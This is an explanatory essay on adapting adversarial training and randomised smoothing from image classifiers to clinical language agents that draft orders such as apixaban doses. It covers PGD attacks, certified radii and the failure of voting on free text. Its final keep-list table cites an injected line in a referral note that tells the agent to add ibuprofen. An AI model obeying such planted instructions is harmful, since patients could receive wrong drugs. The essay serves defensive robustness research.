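# Adapting adversarial training and randomised smoothing from classifiers to clinical language agents

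## How adversarial training and randomised smoothing protect a classifier

Adversarial training and randomised smoothing protect a machine-learning model against inputs that someone has altered to make it fail. In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model while it is still learning and trains it on the inputs that fool it. Randomised smoothing runs the finished model on many copies of an input, each with random noise added, and takes the most common answer, with a proof that no alteration below a certain size can change the result. Researchers developed the standard forms of both methods for image classifiers between 2017 and 2019. The same protection would be useful for language models that read patient records and draft orders, but whether it carries over depends on what the two methods require.

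A classifier takes an input and returns one label from a short, fixed list. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) describes it as a function from n numbers, such as pixel brightnesses, to one of K labels. The model gives each label a score between 0 and 1, with the scores adding up to 1, and outputs the label with the highest score. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) gives the medical example of CheXNet, which takes a chest X-ray and returns a diagnostic category.

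A clinical language agent is a language model that reads patient information, may call tools or retrieve records, and writes advice, notes or draft orders. It reads and writes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. In an invented example used throughout, a family doctor sends a hospital a referral note of 100 tokens about a patient with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to strokes. The agent reads the note and drafts an order for "apixaban 5 mg twice daily". Apixaban is an anticoagulant, a drug that slows clotting. Someone who can alter a few words of the note may be able to change the drug or dose the agent orders.

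### Small changes that flip a label

An adversarial example is an input that differs slightly from an ordinary one and causes the model to make an error. For a classifier f and an input x, the attacker looks for a change δ, small by some agreed measure, such that f(x + δ) differs from f(x).

Whether a change to an image counts as small is usually judged by a norm, a formula that turns the list of pixel changes into a single size. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ0 norm, which is not strictly a norm, counts how many pixels changed. Lecuyer and colleagues point out that a sticker on a stop sign is small in the ℓ0 sense, because it changes only a few pixels, though by as much as the attacker likes. A defence's perturbation set is the collection of altered inputs it should withstand.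 For images this is nearly always a ball, meaning every image within some distance ε of the original.

Without a defence, medical classifiers have almost no resistance to adversarial attacks. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) trained networks on five sets of small medical images, including tissue slides, CT slices and chest X-rays. They then let an attack shift each pixel by at most 4 on a scale of 0 to 255, too little for a person to notice, and accuracy fell to 0.04% or less. One motive for an attack could be insurance fraud, which *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) lists with misdiagnosis among the possible results.

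### Training on the worst input an attack can find

Adversarial training means training a model on the worst inputs that an attack can find inside the perturbation set. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that most later work uses, a minimisation with a maximisation inside it:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

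Here θ stands for the model's parameters, x for a training image, y for its correct label and S for the set of permitted changes. L is the loss, which is high when the model gives the correct label a low score, and E is the average over the training data. The attacker picks the permitted change that makes the loss highest (the inner part), and the developer picks parameters that keep the average of these worst-case losses low (the outer part).

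Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so the developer approximates it with projected gradient descent, or PGD. Despite the name, the attacker uses it to climb. One step reads:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + s · sign(∇L) )

Suppose a pixel has brightness 120, the permitted change is 4 in either direction, and the step size s is 2. The attacker first computes the gradient ∇L and keeps only its sign, which shows whether brightening the pixel would raise or lower the loss. If brightening would raise the loss, the attacker moves the pixel up by the step size, to 122. Every other pixel moves up or down at the same time, according to its own sign. A second step takes the pixel to 124. A third would take it to 126, outside the permitted range, so the projection Π returns it to 124. Mądry and colleagues began each attack from a random point in the ball and took 40 steps per image on MNIST,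 a collection of handwritten digits, and 7 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

In the outer update, the developer keeps the attacked image's original correct label and adjusts the parameters by ordinary gradient descent to reduce the loss on that image. The next batch faces a new attack, computed against the new parameters. Changing the parameters also changes which attack is worst, but Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, shows that for smooth functions, descending along the gradient at the worst-case input still lowers the whole min-max objective. The theorem's conditions do not strictly hold here, because real networks are not smooth everywhere and PGD finds the maximum only approximately. The adversarial loss nevertheless fell steadily in the experiments.

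The protection a network gains from adversarial training depends heavily on the strength of the attack used in training, and also on the network's size. When Mądry and colleagues trained a network against a one-step attack with large permitted changes, it overfitted to that attack and had no resistance to the multi-step PGD attack. A very small network trained against PGD returned the same class for every image. Larger networks did well on digits and only moderately well on photographs. The MNIST network scored 98.8% on clean images and 89.3% under the strongest attack the researchers tried, and the CIFAR-10 network scored 87.3% and 45.8% respectively.

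These figures come from particular attacks, and an attacker could use a different one. If the developer could solve the inner maximisation exactly, a low value would prove that the loss is low for every permitted change. PGD only finds a local maximum, and a higher one may exist. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the local maxima all had similar losses. They conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better, but conceded that isolated higher maxima might exist. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, write that the most anyone can say about such a model is that a specific attack failed. Stronger attacks later broke many defences that had looked sound on this kind of evidence. Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, still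 repeat the warning for medical imaging.

Adversarial training makes medical image classifiers more robust to attack but less accurate on clean images. Under AutoAttack, a strong ensemble of attacks, the adversarially trained networks of Mouton and colleagues kept between 57% and 74% accuracy, while the accuracy of the undefended ones fell to zero. On clean images, the adversarially trained networks lost between 2 and 12 percentage points. For tissue slides, accuracy dropped from 88.55% to 76.08%, which is enough to matter in a pathology department. Mouton and colleagues suggest that networks learn faint patterns that predict the diagnosis well but that tiny changes can reverse, and that adversarial training makes the network do without them. The adversarially trained network for retinal scans also did better on images degraded by blur, noise or compression, scoring 60.90% against 27.72%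 for the ordinary one.

Adversarial training does not always reduce performance on clean images. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) found no statistically significant loss, though the model's task was to judge CT image quality, which is narrower than diagnosis.

In this line of work, the closest system to a language agent is a model that answers written questions about medical images. *SafeMed-R1* (Pramana, Ray and colleagues, 2025) started from a general vision-language model that answered 78% of such questions correctly, and 59.5% under a PGD attack on the image. Ordinary fine-tuning on medical data raised accuracy on clean images to about 95% but lowered accuracy under attack to about 26%. With adversarial training, the version that writes out its reasoning before answering scored 91.47% on clean images and 84.45% under attack.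 The gain is large, but it concerns only one family of attacks, all on pixels. The tests left the wording of the questions unchanged and measured whether the final answer matched the one correct answer.

### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing is meant to provide the proof of robustness that adversarial training lacks. Lecuyer and colleagues developed the first version that worked on large networks. They borrowed from differential privacy, a theory of how to add noise to a database query so that no single record affects the answer much, and treated each pixel as a record. Cohen and colleagues then replaced the privacy argument with a direct geometric one, which guaranteed robustness to larger changes in the input with the same noise. Most people now use "randomised smoothing" to mean this later version.

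The original classifier is called the base model, and the voting procedure around it is called the smoothed model. For a single image, the procedure works as follows.

1. Make 100 copies of the image and add Gaussian noise to each, that is, a random number from a bell curve with standard deviation σ for every pixel. Run the base model on all of them and note the label that comes up most often. This label is the candidate.
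2. Make a new and much larger batch of noisy copies (Cohen and colleagues used 100,000) and count how many times the base model returns the candidate.
3. Turn the count into a lower confidence bound p on the true probability of the candidate under noise. The bound may be wrong with a probability of at most α, for which they chose 0.001.
4. If p is one half or less, abstain: the smoothed model gives no answer.
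5. Otherwise return the candidate together with a certified radius R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function (CDF). Given a share of a bell curve, it returns the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which that share lies. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.933) is about 1.5 because 93.3% of the curve lies below 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. The second batch has to be fresh because a label may have won the first count partly by luck, and a bound calculated from the same votes could then be too high.

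The full theorem also uses the probability of the runner-up label. If the top label has a probability of at least p₁ and every other label has a probability of at most p₂, then R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)). The procedure above sets p₂ to 1 − p₁, the most pessimistic choice, which simplifies the formula to R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p₁).

The user gets a certificate, which is a proof that no input in a stated perturbation set changes a stated property of the output. Here the perturbation set is every image within ℓ2 distance R of the original, the property is the label, and the proof holds with confidence at least 1 − α. The noisy copies can be pictured as a round cloud centred on x, with at least a fraction p of the cloud in the region where the base model returns the candidate label. When the attacker moves x by δ, the whole cloud moves with it, and the formula comes from working out how much of the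 cloud can leave the region.

How much of the vote the candidate loses when an attacker moves the image depends on the shape of the candidate's region. That shape is unknown, so the proof assumes the worst one possible. Cohen and colleagues show, with an argument close to the Neyman–Pearson lemma of statistical testing, that the worst case is a region with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's direction. If a fraction p of the cloud of noisy copies lies on the candidate's side, the boundary is σ · Φ⁻¹(p) from the centre. The candidate wins the vote as long as the attacker moves the centre less than that distance, because more than half of the cloud stays on its side. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.933, the distance is 0.75. An attacker who moves the image by 0.5 cuts the candidate's share to Φ(1.5 − 1), about 69%, and a move of 0.75 cuts it to one half. Cohen and colleagues also prove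 that no larger radius can be guaranteed from this information, because for any longer move, some base model gives the same vote at the original image but a different winner after the move.

The theorem assumes nothing about the base model, which can be a neural network of any size or design, or any other function, even a random one. This is the main reason to hope that smoothing might suit a language model, whose inner workings are far too complex for other methods of proof.

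A certificate proves that no permitted attack changes the model's output, but that output may still be wrong. Evaluations therefore report certified accuracy, which is the share of test images on which the smoothed model is correct and has a certified radius of at least a given size. The certificate also doesn't cover the model's confidence, which a clinician may use to decide whether to order another test. Fillioux and colleagues tried to bound how far that confidence can drift from the truth under attack. They had to approximate one quantity in the bound, so the result is useful but weaker than a proof. The bound held in roughly 90% to 99% of cases on familiar data, and in fewer when the data shifted.

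The base model must also cope with noise. Ordinary networks do not, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images. More noise gives larger certified radii but lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, their smoothed model with σ = 0.25 classified 67% of images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5. For radius 3 they needed σ = 1, and accuracy fell to 44% and certified accuracy to 12%. These radii are small. An ℓ2 distance of 1 allows an attacker to change 100 pixels by 25 levels out of 255 each, or 1,000 pixels by 8.

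### What the votes cost

Even if all n noisy copies get the same label, the radius is limited, because a finite number of runs cannot show that the true probability of that label is 1. In that case, the best lower bound on the probability is α to the power 1/n. The table shows the resulting radius for σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001.

| Runs, all with the same label | Lower bound p | Certified radius R |
|---|---|---|
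| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.993 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.91 |

Each row takes ten times as much computation as the one above it and adds less to the radius. Votes that are not unanimous give a smaller radius. If 90 of 100 copies agree, the bound is about 0.78 and the radius about 0.38, half the radius for a unanimous vote. If 65 or fewer agree, the bound falls below one half and the smoothed model abstains.

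A smoothed model needs fewer runs if it only has to give an answer, without stating a radius. Cohen and colleagues found that on ordinary ImageNet images, the model abstained 12% of the time with 100 runs, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can force abstentions by pushing the vote close to a tie, even from inside the certified radius. Whether this does harm depends on how abstentions are handled. Lecuyer and colleagues suggested acting only on certified predictions and leaving the rest to a person, so in a hospital a large number of abstentions would create a lot of extra work for staff.

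In 2019, certifying one ImageNet picture with 100,000 runs took 110 seconds. Much recent work aims to reduce this time. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) derives scaling laws under which a hundredth or a thousandth of the usual samples is enough, with minimal loss. The table shows that this loss must affect the largest radii first. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation and speeds up certification nearly tenfold. *RRISE* (2026) trains a second network to estimate the radius in a single pass, which is worthwhile when many inputs share one base model and one noise level.

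### Smoothing on medical images

*PromptSmooth* (Hussein, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024 MICCAI conference on medical imaging) uses randomised smoothing to certify the predictions of medical vision-language models. These models compare an image with a set of sentences, one for each possible diagnosis, and pick the sentence that fits best, so they are effectively classifiers. Because they were trained on clean images, they handle noise badly, and retraining them from scratch takes more data and computing power than most hospitals have.

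Hussein and colleagues adjusted the sentences and left the model unchanged. They replaced the words around the name of the diagnosis with adjustable tokens, and tuned these so that the model classified noisy images well. The few-shot version of the tuning uses 16 labelled examples of each class. The zero-shot version uses no labels. It makes 100 noisy copies of the test image and takes one gradient step towards tokens that give confident and consistent answers on them. PromptSmooth combines the two. Each certificate then used 10,000 noisy copies with α = 0.001.

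The table gives certified accuracy, in per cent, on colon tissue slides in nine classes. Diffusion smoothing, the strongest earlier method in the comparison, uses a separate image-generating model to remove the noise before classification.

| Method | R = 0.1 | R = 0.25 | R = 0.5 | R = 0.75 | R = 1.0 | R = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original sentences | 49.4 | 38.2 | 20.8 | 17.6 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
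| Diffusion smoothing | 57.0 | 49.0 | 41.0 | 34.0 | 26.0 | 16.0 |
| Few-shot tuning only | 78.2 | 67.6 | 52.2 | 35.6 | 26.4 | 17.6 |
| PromptSmooth | 81.8 | 81.0 | 74.8 | 73.2 | 48.4 | 45.6 |
| PromptSmooth, accuracy without attack | 82.0 | 82.0 | 76.6 | 76.6 | 54.0 | 54.0 |

PromptSmooth is well ahead at every radius. It is also fast, taking 40 seconds to train and 1.9 seconds per certificate, compared with 4 minutes 40 seconds per certificate for diffusion smoothing. The last row falls in steps because Hussein and colleagues picked the best noise level for each radius. The steps come at the largest radius each noise level can certify when every vote agrees. With 10,000 runs, these limits are 0.32 for noise of 0.1, 0.80 for noise of 0.25, and 1.60 for noise of 0.5.

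The figure of 11.0% for the original sentences at the larger radii needs care, because the accuracy without attack is also 11.0% there, and guessing among nine classes would score about 11%. A model that gives the same answer to every input is perfectly stable, so smoothing will certify it. Something similar seems to happen on chest X-rays. On a three-class pneumonia dataset, PromptSmooth has a certified accuracy of 33.4% at radius 0.5, and 34.6% without attack. The gap is small because the model is barely better than guessing even without attack.

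The other concerns the theorem, which compares the votes of one fixed base model at two inputs. Zero-shot tuning fits the tokens to each test image, so an attacked image would get slightly different tokens and hence a slightly different base model. By itself, the theorem covers only the model with its tokens frozen. Few-shot tuning happens once, in advance, and avoids this problem, so its row in the table is safer to quote.

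MICCAI's published reviews of the paper contain a more basic objection. One reviewer had complained that robustness involves more than Gaussian noise. Hussein and colleagues correctly answered in their rebuttal that the noise is only a means to the certificate, which holds against any attack inside the ℓ2 radius. One of the senior reviewers read the rebuttal but still recommended rejection, asking, "Why should adversarial attacks be constrained under L2 norm?" A real attacker need not stay inside the radius. For images, a partial answer is that two pictures a short ℓ2 distance apart look alike, so a classifier that treats them differently has clearly made a mistake.

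### What both methods take for granted

Adversarial training and randomised smoothing were developed for classification because it provides four things they need. A medication order such as "apixaban 5 mg twice daily" does not obviously provide them.

1. The output comes from a finite set of labels, so votes can pile up on one of them.
2. Each input has one correct label, so the loss has a fixed target and it is clear when an attack has succeeded.
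3. The input space has a meaningful distance, so a small enough change leaves the correct answer as it was.
4. Repeated runs are cheap, so a developer can afford several attack steps for every training image and thousands of noisy copies for every certificate.

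## What fails when the output is free text

A language model builds its output one token at a time instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and an answer of 100 tokens, it can produce 50,000¹⁰⁰ different answers, or about 10⁴⁷⁰. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) uses the same two figures to explain why guarantees for classifiers do not carry over to text.

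In practice, a model can word the same advice in many ways, so the votes spread across the different wordings. The number of possible outputs does little harm by itself, because the smoothing theorem holds for any number of labels. If the agent always drafted its order in the same words, the votes would concentrate on those words as they do on a diagnosis.

### One vote for every wording

Suppose the agent reads 100 randomly altered copies of the referral note and recommends apixaban every time, but in 100 different wordings. If smoothing counts each wording as a separate answer, each gets one vote. The lower confidence bound on any one wording's probability is then about 0.00001. The smoothed model needs a bound above one half to return an answer, so it abstains.

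Short outputs can fail in the same way. If 45 copies produce "apixaban 5 mg twice daily", 35 produce "apixaban 5 mg BD" and 20 produce "5 mg apixaban b.i.d.", all 100 orders mean the same thing, but the most common wording has 45 votes and needs at least 66. Seferis and colleagues conclude that counting each different answer as a separate class makes smoothing "essentially useless".

In principle, a text can win with less than half the vote, because the full theorem only requires a gap between the winner and the runner-up. But the gap would be tiny. If the leading text has a probability of 8% and no other text has more than 5%, then with σ = 0.5 the radius is 0.25 · (Φ⁻¹(0.08) − Φ⁻¹(0.05)), or 0.06, compared with 0.75 for a unanimous vote of 100. The developer would also need a much larger sample to establish such a narrow lead.

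Votes can split even when nobody alters the input. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines sent a large open model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, a setting at which the model always takes the most probable next token. The runs produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. The texts differed because a server handles requests in batches, the batch size affects the order in which it adds numbers, and rounding makes the sum depend slightly on that order. When the company rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 texts were identical. A hospital could do the same, but smoothing works by altering the input, and the variation this causes would remain.

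Much of the work on smoothing for text avoids the problem by keeping to classification. *CluCERT* (2025), for example, replaces random words in a sentence with similar ones, but its base model still maps each sentence to a class label.

### Every token depends on the ones before it

Votes concentrate on single tokens even when they scatter across whole texts, so an obvious fix is to treat each token as a separate classification with 50,000 labels. In the Feynman test, all 1,000 runs produced the same first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens" and 8 with "New York City". That would be a decisive vote for a classifier, but by the end of the answer each distinct text accounted for less than 8% of the runs.

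The reason is that a language model conditions each token on everything it has already written. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, write the probability of a whole answer as a product:

P(y₁, …, y_T | x) = ∏ P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt and yₜ is the token at position t. Ghitu and Wicker point out that a certificate for the token at position i therefore assumes that all earlier tokens stay the same. In the anticoagulant order, a certificate for the "5" shows that the model writes "5" after "apixaban". If the attacker can turn "apixaban" into "rivaroxaban", a related drug with a different usual dose, the certificate no longer applies.

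A very small disturbance can start such a change. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models on the same questions under 12 combinations of graphics card, number of cards and batch size, always taking the most probable token. In one example, the probabilities on one set-up were 49.75% for "know" and 43.91% for "have". On another, they were 46.64% for "know" and 46.65% for "have", so the two answers diverged from that word on. A model that reasons at length before answering was affected most. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the standard deviation across set-ups was 9 percentage points for its accuracy and about 9,000 tokens for the length of its answers. Calculating with more digits removed nearly all of this variation.

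Token certificates can still be combined soundly if the smoothed model generates the answer one token at a time. It takes a vote on the first token, appends the winner to every altered copy of the note, then votes on the second token, and so on. If no permitted attack changes the first token, the second vote starts from the same partial answer as it would without an attack, and the same reasoning applies to each later token. The whole answer therefore stays the same under any attack within the smallest certified radius of its tokens.

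That minimum weakens the guarantee most, because a single position where two synonyms split the vote evenly ends the certificate for everything after it. Ghitu and Wicker used this kind of chain against data poisoning, where the attacker alters training data, and could certify only the first six to eight tokens on average against one altered example. The confidence level also needs adjusting, because 100 certificates that each have a 0.1% chance of being wrong have up to a 10% chance of containing an error. Tightening each one to 0.001% brings the total back to 0.1% and lowers the radius for 100 unanimous votes only from 0.75 to 0.62.

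### The time it takes to vote

A classifier returns its label in one pass through the network, while a language model needs one pass for every token it writes. In a test by Thinking Machines, a model with 8 billion parameters, small by current standards, took 26 seconds on one graphics card to write 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each. At that speed, 10,000 answers take over 4 minutes and 100,000 take about 43 minutes. PromptSmooth, the method for medical images, took 1.9 seconds to compute each certificate from 10,000 runs.

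Four minutes may be acceptable for a draft order that a pharmacist will look at later in the day, but not for a reply in a live conversation. More hardware would shorten the wait, while a model that reasons before it answers would lengthen it. If each answer requires 10,000 tokens of reasoning, 10,000 answers would take seven hours at the same speed.

### A loss that measures wording

Adversarial training has a different problem with free text. A classifier's loss depends only on the probability of the correct label. For a language model, the developer usually supplies a reference answer and averages over its T tokens:

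L = −(1/T) · Σ ln P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

For example, a reference answer might have 60 tokens, one of which is the "5" in "5 mg". The model gives every token a probability of 0.9 when it reads the original note. The table compares this with the results of two possible attacks on the note.

| Probabilities the model gives to the reference answer | Mean loss |
|---|---|
| All 60 tokens at 0.9 | 0.105 |
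| Dose token at 0.01, other 59 at 0.9 | 0.18 |
| Ten wording tokens at 0.1, other 50 at 0.9 | 0.47 |

In the middle row, the model will almost certainly write the wrong dose. In the bottom row, it has shifted to a harmless paraphrase, but the loss rises nearly five times as much. An attack that maximises this loss will therefore produce the paraphrase, and training on the result will mostly teach the model to restore the reference wording. Longer answers make the imbalance worse. In a 600-token discharge summary, one wrong dose raises the mean loss by less than 0.01.

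The developer can give the dose token extra weight, and in this example a weight of 5 is just enough to put the wrong dose ahead of the paraphrase. This helps when the developer knows in advance which tokens are dangerous, but not when an answer leaves out a warning, because no single token makes that answer dangerous.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, argue that the difficulty is general. Against image classifiers, automated attacks maximise the loss and consistently find more damaging inputs than people do. For language models, there is no formal loss for harmfulness, so researchers maximise a stand-in, such as the probability that the answer opens with "Sure, I can help you with that". The search is still hard because text changes in whole tokens, and people still find stronger attacks by hand. The stand-in was designed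 for requests that a model should refuse. It is of little use for an anticoagulant order, where the agent is supposed to help and the opening words are the same whether the dose is right or wrong.

The missing loss also makes it hard to tell whether an attack has worked. With a classifier, the developer compares two labels. If the developer requires two texts to match exactly, every paraphrase counts as a successful attack. Schwinn and colleagues note that people who compare the texts by meaning may disagree about what is harmful.

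### Small edits that should change the answer

A small enough change to an image leaves the correct label unchanged, but even a one-token edit to a clinical note can change the correct action. Suppose an agent is about to order an anticoagulant, and someone deletes "no" from "no history of bleeding" in the referral note. The agent should now hold the order or send it to a doctor for review, because anticoagulants make bleeding worse. A certificate that no one-token edit changes the order would guarantee that the agent makes a mistake here.

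Researchers call this fault excessive invariance. In an invariance-based adversarial example, the correct answer changes but the model's output stays the same, the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann et al., 2020) showed that defences against ordinary adversarial examples can make a model more vulnerable to invariance-based ones.

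Researchers altered images of handwritten digits, within the usual limits on pixel changes, until people saw a different digit. One model they tested had a proof that it would classify at least 87% of test images correctly, even if an attacker changed every pixel by up to 0.4 on a scale of 0 to 1. On 100 automatically altered images, the model returned the original label 96% of the time, but its labels matched those of human evaluators on only 63%. On 50 images that one of the researchers had altered by hand, they matched on 12%. The proof was correct, but it also covered images that had turned into other digits, and for those the guaranteed label was wrong.

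Undefended networks did better on this test. No pixel was changed by more than 0.3, and among the altered images that people read as a new digit, an undefended network agreed with them on 33%, while the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues agreed on none.

*Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) found a similar trade-off in text. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another. One attack replaced words with synonyms, which should not change the judgement, and the other replaced one word with its opposite, which should usually change it. The table gives the share of attacks that fooled BERT, a language model the researchers had trained as a classifier.

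| Training method | Synonym attack | Antonym attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| Standard adversarial training | 21.7% | 56.5% |
| SAFER (random synonyms, for certification) | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| Balanced training on synonyms and antonyms | 25.7% | 34.3% |

SAFER gave the best protection against synonyms and the worst against antonyms. Standard adversarial training left the antonym figure almost unchanged, so protecting against synonyms does not always weaken protection against antonyms, at least at moderate levels of protection. Balanced training moves the representations of a sentence and its synonym version together and pushes the antonym version away. It reduced both weaknesses but kept less than half of SAFER's gain on synonyms. The undefended model already missed more than half of the reversals in meaning, so defences can aggravate this fault but did not create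 it.

With images, the developer can choose a radius too small to turn one digit into another. When distance counts edited tokens in a text, the smallest nonzero radius is one edit, which can be enough to change the correct order. A harmless rewrite of the whole referral note might change 60 tokens. The developer would like a distance that always puts notes with the same correct order closer together than notes with different correct orders. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building such a distance is as hard as solving the task, because anyone who had it could take one example note for each possible order, find the example closest to a new note, and copy its order without error.

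The same difficulty affects a version of smoothing that does not use labels. In *Center Smoothing*, Kumar and Goldstein (2021) run the base model on many noisy copies of the input and return the output with the smallest median distance to the others. They then certify that a small change to the input moves this output by no more than a stated distance. The proof draws one ball around the output for the original input and another around the output for the attacked input. If each ball contains more than half of the outputs sampled for the attacked input, the two must share at least one output, so their centres cannot be far apart.

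This shows that smoothing can work without a vote over identical answers, but it needs a distance between outputs that at least roughly obeys the triangle inequality. For clinical text, that distance would have to reflect clinical meaning. Counting changed characters would not work, because "apixaban 5 mg" and "apixaban 50 mg" differ by only one. A certificate that the order changes by at most one character would therefore permit a tenfold overdose.

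### Stability and validity

A guarantee that the answer never changes can thus be too strict about wording, and after some edits it is simply the wrong thing to want. Ghitu and Wicker, who also built a method called Targeted Partition Aggregation to certify the alternative, distinguish two properties. They define them for poisoned training data. For an altered input, with f as the model, x as the original note and S as the perturbation set, the definitions become:

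- Stability: f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in S.
- Validity: f(x′) is not in H for every x′ in S, where H is a defined set of harmful outputs.

One of their examples is advice on cleaning a kitchen surface. The safe answer begins with "You" and recommends bleach and water, while the dangerous one begins with "To" and recommends mixing bleach with ammonia. The change from "You" to "To" already violates stability, although it is harmless. Only the recommendation to add ammonia violates validity. Their example of a text that does need stability is a laboratory instruction, where changing 2.3 g of a compound to 2.2 g changes the procedure.

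Clinical outputs contain both kinds of text, often in the same document.

| Output of the agent | Property needed | What the attacker must not achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Drug, dose and frequency in a draft order | Stability, for edits that leave the clinical facts alone | Any change in these values |
| Choice of patient record to open | Stability | A switch to another patient |
| Advice written for the patient | Validity | An instruction to double the dose or ignore bleeding |
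| Summary written for a colleague | Validity | Omission of the bleeding history |

The order must also be valid when an edit does change the facts. If an edit removes "no" from the note, the agent should be free to change the order, but never to 50 mg.

Neither property makes an answer correct. A stable answer can still be wrong, and an agent that refuses every request is fully valid if H contains only harmful text. Defining H is also harder in medicine than in the usual research on harmful requests. Rando and colleagues observe that instructions for building explosives are unacceptable whatever the prompt, but an order for apixaban 5 mg is right for one patient and dangerous for another, so H has to depend on the patient.

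Neither adversarial training nor randomised smoothing can recover a fact from the note alone once an attacker has reversed it. If an attacker changes "history of bleeding" to "no history of bleeding", the altered note could accurately describe another patient. To find the true history, the agent would need another source, such as the patient's earlier records.

### Decisions inside the text

These failures suggest that the prospects for defence are poor. Rando and colleagues see "little hope to build defenses upon principled foundations" because nobody has formally defined the attacker's goal or bounded the attacks.

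Much of what matters in clinical text is already discrete, which is the best answer to these problems. Suppose a hospital stocks six anticoagulants and allows up to eight doses and five schedules for each. That makes at most 240 possible orders, fewer than the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. If randomised smoothing counts orders, 100 different wordings of the same order count as 100 votes for it. Adversarial training also gets a better loss if the loss is measured on the order alone. The loss then rises from 0.105 to 4.6 when the probability of the right order falls from 0.9 to 0.01, and does not change when the text is paraphrased.

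Seferis and colleagues sort the outputs of models that read images into classes. A service robot has a fixed set of commands, such as moving forward or opening its gripper, and each can serve as a class. For open-ended answers, they use a second model to label the text as harmful or harmless, or to group answers by meaning. Rando and colleagues, like Schwinn and colleagues, recommend work on narrow, well-defined problems. They also accept that success is often easy to measure when an attacker wants an agent to take a particular action, such as sending an email. Placing a clinical order is also an action of this kind.

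This reply makes the vote work again, and it fixes the loss when the harm is in the order itself. It helps less with the sentences around the order. A doctor who reads "no bleeding risk identified" above a correctly formatted prescription may approve it without checking, and a certificate for the drug and dose would not cover that sentence. The input problem also remains. Even with only 240 possible orders, the developer still has to decide which edits to the referral note should leave the order unchanged, and deleting "no" cannot be one of them.

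## Specifying the input changes and clinical harms to defend against

Before training a model against altered notes or certifying its answers, a developer has to specify which alterations to consider. For an image classifier, a norm and a radius define them. A clinical agent needs two lists. The keep list contains input changes that must not affect the decision, such as a synonym or a typing error. The change list contains those that must alter it, such as a deleted "no" or a worse kidney result. The developer also has to specify the harmful outputs that the agent must never produce, however the note has changed.

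The two lists cover opposite failures. If an agent changes its order after an edit on the keep list, it has made a wrongful change, which is the failure that ordinary adversarial examples cause. Wrongful constancy, the clinical form of excessive invariance, occurs when the agent keeps the same order after an edit on the change list.

### Two lists for one order

Suppose the referral note describes an 82-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation. She weighs 72 kg, takes bisoprolol for her heart rate and has no history of bleeding. Her creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work badly, is 1.1 mg/dL. The US label for apixaban recommends 2.5 mg twice daily, instead of the usual 5 mg, for patients with atrial fibrillation who meet at least two of three criteria: being 80 or older, weighing 60 kg or less, and having a creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL or more. This patient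 meets only the age criterion, so the correct dose is 5 mg twice daily.

| Keep list: the order must stay the same | Example | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym or abbreviation | "atrial fibrillation" becomes "AF" | Only abbreviations with one meaning |
| Typing error | "fibrillation" becomes "fibrilation" | Not in numbers, units or drug names |
| Brand for generic name | "bisoprolol" becomes "Concor" | Same drug, same strength |
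| Equivalent unit | "1.1 mg/dL" becomes "97 µmol/L" | Correct conversion |
| Irrelevant detail | A new sentence about a neighbour who takes warfarin | Nothing about the patient herself |
| Injected instruction | A new line telling the agent to order ibuprofen too | Any wording, up to a stated length |

The limits on the listed input changes matter as much as the entries. For example, "MS" can mean multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis (a narrowed heart valve), and only mitral stenosis affects the choice of anticoagulant.

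| Change list: the output must change | Example | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | "no history of bleeding" loses its "no" | Hold the order and send it to a doctor |
| Kidney function | Creatinine goes from 1.1 to 1.6 mg/dL | 2.5 mg twice daily |
| Unit | "72 kg" becomes "72 lb" | Query the weight, since 72 lb is only 33 kg |
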